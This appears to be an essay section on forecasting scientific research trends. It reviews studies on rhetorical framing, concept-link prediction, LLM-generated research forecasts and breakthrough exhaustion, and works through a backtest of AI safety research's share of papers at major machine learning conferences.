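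Prabhakaran and colleagues started with 83,559 abstracts whose authors had labelled the sections. A program trained on these assigned 87% of the sentences in unseen abstracts to the right section. They then ran it on 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience. A topic model found 500 topics in each field, and a clustering program sorted them into growing, declining and flat by the shape of their popularity curves. Finally, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could tell the growing topics from the declining ones using only their roles in the abstracts.

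| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.3% |
| Always guessing the larger group | 56.1% |
| Roles in the first five years | 72.1% |
| Roles at the start and end of all twenty years | 74.2% |

Topics that authors mostly mentioned as results tended to decline, and topics used as data or methods tended to grow. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that a topic producing many results is near its peak, while a tool that others are picking up can still spread.

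A live forecast would be harder. The classifier was never given flat topics, which made up 329 of the 500 in physical chemistry, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which topics will stay flat. The topics and their curves also came from all twenty years of data, including the years to be predicted. Most importantly, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared their classifier only with guessing. A topic that grew for five years often keeps growing, and they didn't test whether knowing its role improves on a prediction based on past growth alone.

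A role isn't a frame in Entman's sense either, since it leaves out who is harmed and who is to blame. The idea would still be easy to try on safety research. If early papers reported a jailbreak as their result and later ones used jailbreaks as a tool for studying something else, the 2016 pattern would imply that jailbreaks could still grow as a topic. Yu, Pan and colleagues applied the same approach to single concepts instead of topics in *Predicting Concept-based Research Trends with Rhetorical Framing*.

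### New links between concepts

A second line of research looks only at which concepts authors combine, not at how they present them. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers on arXiv, linking two concepts if they appear together in a title or abstract. The journal version, *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

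Krenn and colleagues tested ten methods for ranking 10 million pairs of unlinked concepts by how likely researchers were to combine them within one, three or five years. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a pair that later became linked above one that didn't. Random ranking gets 50%. The best methods reached 93% for new links and more than 99.5% for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

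Much of this success comes from how popular concepts already are. One of the ten methods adds up the number of links each concept has, on the assumption that well-connected concepts, such as "neural network", will keep making connections. It needs no training, yet it outperformed some of the machine learning methods, though it never came first.

When links are rare, a method with a high AUC can also be wrong about most of the links it predicts. Only 1–3% of the pairs became linked. If 200 of 10,000 pairs will link, a method with an AUC of 93% might find 160 of them and wrongly flag 980 others, so only 14% of the links it predicted would form.

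Krenn and colleagues note that their method can't invent new concepts or tell whether a new combination will matter. The first limit is serious for safety research, where much recent growth has been in subjects that barely existed in 2020. On the second, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.948 for predicting which new concept pairs would have high impact. A newer network study, *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), again forecasts only the links between concepts, not whether they lead to important papers.

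### Recent forecasts of research trends

*What's next?* (Ofer, Kaufman and Linial, 2023) uses a fairer test, training only on earlier years and testing on later ones. It forecasts the popularity of 125 topics, mostly biomedical, five years ahead. The model correctly predicted whether a topic would rise or fall 88% of the time, against 70% for a simple baseline. The baseline is high because most of the chosen topics rose, and some came from a Wikipedia list of emerging technologies, which favours topics that had already succeeded.

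One signal of a topic's decline was a high ratio of review articles to original research. But this signal can become misleading when publishing rules change. For example, arXiv limited review articles in 2025, so a model trained on earlier years could mistakenly predict a boom in AI ethics or safety from the drop in reviews.

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant benchmark for AI. It assigns 202 topics to 98,000 AI papers and tests forecasts of how much each topic's share changed between one year (October 2023 to September 2024) and the next. It scores the forecasts by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the true average change for every topic.

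| Rule | R² | Correlation with the real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the monthly trend in a straight line | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Favour topics whose authors have a strong citation record | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Favour topics whose papers have many citations | −2.37 | 0.61 |

The straight line does almost as well as the best rule, but both miss most of the change. The citation rule has the highest correlation but a very poor R², because it ranks the topics fairly well but gets the sizes badly wrong. A tracker that reported only correlations would make it look best. Ajith and colleagues tested only simple rules on this task, so a better model may well exist.

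Language models can forecast in more detail. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the recent papers in 52 machine learning topics and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue over the following months. The study repeated this from 12 monthly starting points, and a second language model judged whether later papers matched the ideas. One forecast for safety research was an automated search for multi-turn jailbreaks with planned tactics. The judge matched it to a paper that used seven predefined attacks, but not to one whose system discovered its own strategies.

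When GPT-4.1 worked directly from 20 recent abstracts, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper 49% of the time. That rose to 76% when it first condensed a longer list of papers into a paragraph. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, reached 95% with the same method, but its ideas were vaguer. Across the models Li and colleagues checked for specificity, the most specific ideas matched a later paper 21% of the time and the vaguest 41%.

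The paper also reports that human judges barely agreed on matches in an earlier version of the study (a kappa of 0.135) and that the models may have seen some of the "future" papers in training. Its comparison lacks the equivalent of a no-change rule, which would submit last month's papers as forecasts and count how many found a match. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the 76% is foresight and how much is the field continuing what it was already doing.

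*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains models to write proposals that resemble later papers. Judging which papers will matter seems harder. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models couldn't reliably separate future high-impact papers from ordinary ones, but a model of how topics had been moving did better on 3,200 arXiv papers.

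### Breakthroughs and the shape of a trend

These forecasts mostly assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, give a reason to doubt this. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, and measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords with the Gini coefficient (0 means every keyword is equally common, and values near 1 mean a few dominate). The coefficient was flat until 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI writing tools may have added to the later part of the rise by making vocabulary more alike, but they can't explain its start.

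Lu and colleagues recorded 918,862 cases in which an author's main field changed among AI, systems and theory. In 54% of them, the new field was AI.

They also counted the number of active ideas, treating every noun that appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years as an idea, and as dead after three years' absence. After the image model AlexNet in 2012, and again after the transformer, the number of active ideas rose towards a ceiling and then dropped below it, further after the transformer. They conclude that a strong breakthrough attracts so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would come.

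This last result is less secure than the rise in concentration. The fitted curve has six adjustable parameters, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly points, so a close fit is weak evidence for the curve. The results for the most recent years are also uncertain, because a noun counts only if it appears in ten papers the following year too. The data come from a December 2025 copy of the catalogue, which probably lacked many papers from that year. Lu and colleagues say there is too little data since 2022 for a definitive claim.

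Growth often slows as it nears a ceiling, and a short series can't show how near the ceiling is. The table extends safety's share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS along three curves, each passing exactly through 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 10% ceiling is invented.

| Assumed shape | 2025 (actual share 6.1%) | Forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10% | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Straight line | 6.3% | 12.4% |
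| Same percentage growth each year | 5.9% | 16.4% |

All three are within half a point of the real figure for 2025, but their forecasts for 2028 are nearly seven points apart. A new breakthrough could make all of them wrong, and Lu and colleagues found no signal in publications or peer reviews that reliably predicts one. If safety research has grown mainly because language models did, its growth may slow when theirs does, whatever researchers think about the risks.

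### Why safety framing is hard to test

The three-conference count has eight yearly points, from 2019 to 2026, which gives seven pairs for testing whether framing in one year predicts safety's share the next. With seven pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, but two rising series can easily reach that. For example, the numbers 1 to 7, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, have a correlation of 0.93 with the following year's safety share. Anything that rose steadily over those years would look like a leading indicator, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

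The usual remedy is to compare yearly changes instead of levels. That leaves six pairs and raises the threshold to about 0.81.

ChatGPT's release also makes it harder to test whether framing predicts the field's direction. Within about a year of the release, LessWrong posts, survey forecasts, authors' writing habits and the choice of research subjects had all shifted. Whichever shifted first would seem to predict the others, even if ChatGPT caused all the shifts. Monthly data would add more points, but they would still cover only one such event.

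The framing data are also sparsest just before the jump, when a forecaster would need them most. The three-conference count has 48 safety papers for 2022. If five of them mentioned harm to people, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 5% to 22%, so a doubling from one year to the next could easily be noise. Conference papers also lag behind research, because researchers have often chosen their subject a year or more before publication. By the time a new frame appears in the proceedings, research may already have shifted. Preprints, forum posts and talks are more promising places to look for early signs.

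### A fair backtest

A backtest asks how well a method would have forecast the past. For framing, it could work like this:

1. Choose a past date and use only the texts available by then.
2. Forecast each topic's share of papers two years later.
3. Make the same forecast with two simple rules. The no-change rule repeats the latest share, and the straight-line rule adds the change over the previous two years.
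4. When the real share is known, compare the errors.
5. Repeat for other dates and many subfields.

Here are the two rules applied to safety's share in the three-conference count. A framing forecast would add a third column of errors.

| Data end in | Forecast for | No change | Straight line | Actual share | Error, no change | Error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2023 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
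| 2022 | 2024 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.2% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 2025 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 4.1 | 0.9 |

The errors are in percentage points. For the third row, for example, the straight-line rule takes 1.5%, adds the 0.8 points gained since 2021 and forecasts 2.3%. A simple measure of skill is

skill = 1 − (total error of the method / total error of the rule)

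The straight line's total error is 8.0 points and the no-change rule's is 12.7, so the line's skill is 1 − 8.0/12.7 = 0.37. A forecast based on framing should be scored against the straight line, so it would need an average error below 2.0 points to be useful. Nearly all of the line's error is in the two middle rows, so in practice the method would have had to predict the 2024 jump from texts written by 2022 or 2023.

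Four rows are far too few to judge a method, and two of them depend on the same jump. Scoring other subfields separately can help. Interpretability and red-teaming have enough papers for this, but the count includes only five on model organisms and two on AI welfare. A better test would forecast every topic in machine learning, as Ajith and colleagues did, and compare topics within the same year to cancel out any effect ChatGPT had on all of them. It would check whether, among topics that had been growing equally fast, those whose abstracts had begun to describe more danger grew faster afterwards. Because topics rise and fall together, 202 topics at four dates wouldn't amount to 808 separate trials, so the error bars should come from the differences between dates.

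Even if the texts are frozen at the cut-off date, the definitions used to label them can reflect later knowledge. Few people in 2020 would have made Silva's distinction between attacks on language models and attacks on image models. The training data of a 2026 labelling model also covers what became important later, so the model may be more likely to label an old paper on faulty rewards as safety research. The safety shares in the table have this flaw. A strict backtest would take its definitions from research agendas published before the cut-off date.

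Whoever runs the test should also write down beforehand what would count as failure. Silva did this for a different question, stating that one expectation would fail if research on race grew alongside safety research at the machine learning and language conferences. A framing forecast could count as a failure if, for instance, it doesn't beat the straight line on at least three dates out of four.

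### When the forecast changes the field

A tracker's forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict, because researchers and funders read them and respond. For example, a tracker might forecast that papers on controlling untrusted models will stay rare. If a funder responds by paying for 40 projects and the count rises from nine to 60, the forecast is wrong because the funder acted on it. A forecast can also come true partly because people believed it, for instance if a prediction that the number of interpretability papers will double attracts students who want to join a growing subject.

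The second case may be more common, given how many researchers have already followed the crowd into AI. Language models could strengthen this tendency. When Ajith and colleagues used GPT-5 and other programs to simulate a year of AI papers, the simulated papers were less varied than real ones and increasingly resembled those generated earlier in the same run. If thousands of researchers ask the same few models what the field will study next, their choices of topic could become less varied too.

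Measures of framing are easier to distort than counts of research, because changing a sentence takes less work than changing a project. If a funder started to reward abstracts that mention harm to people, more abstracts would mention it within a year. Nishi and colleagues found that authors often responded to ethics flags in the same way.

A team running a tracker could keep some forecasts secret to test whether publishing them influences the field. With 40 subfields, the team could publish forecasts for 20 chosen at random and have a third party hold the rest for two years. If the subfields with published forecasts then moved towards their forecasts more often than the others did, publication probably had an effect. With only 20 subfields in each group, a small effect would probably go undetected.
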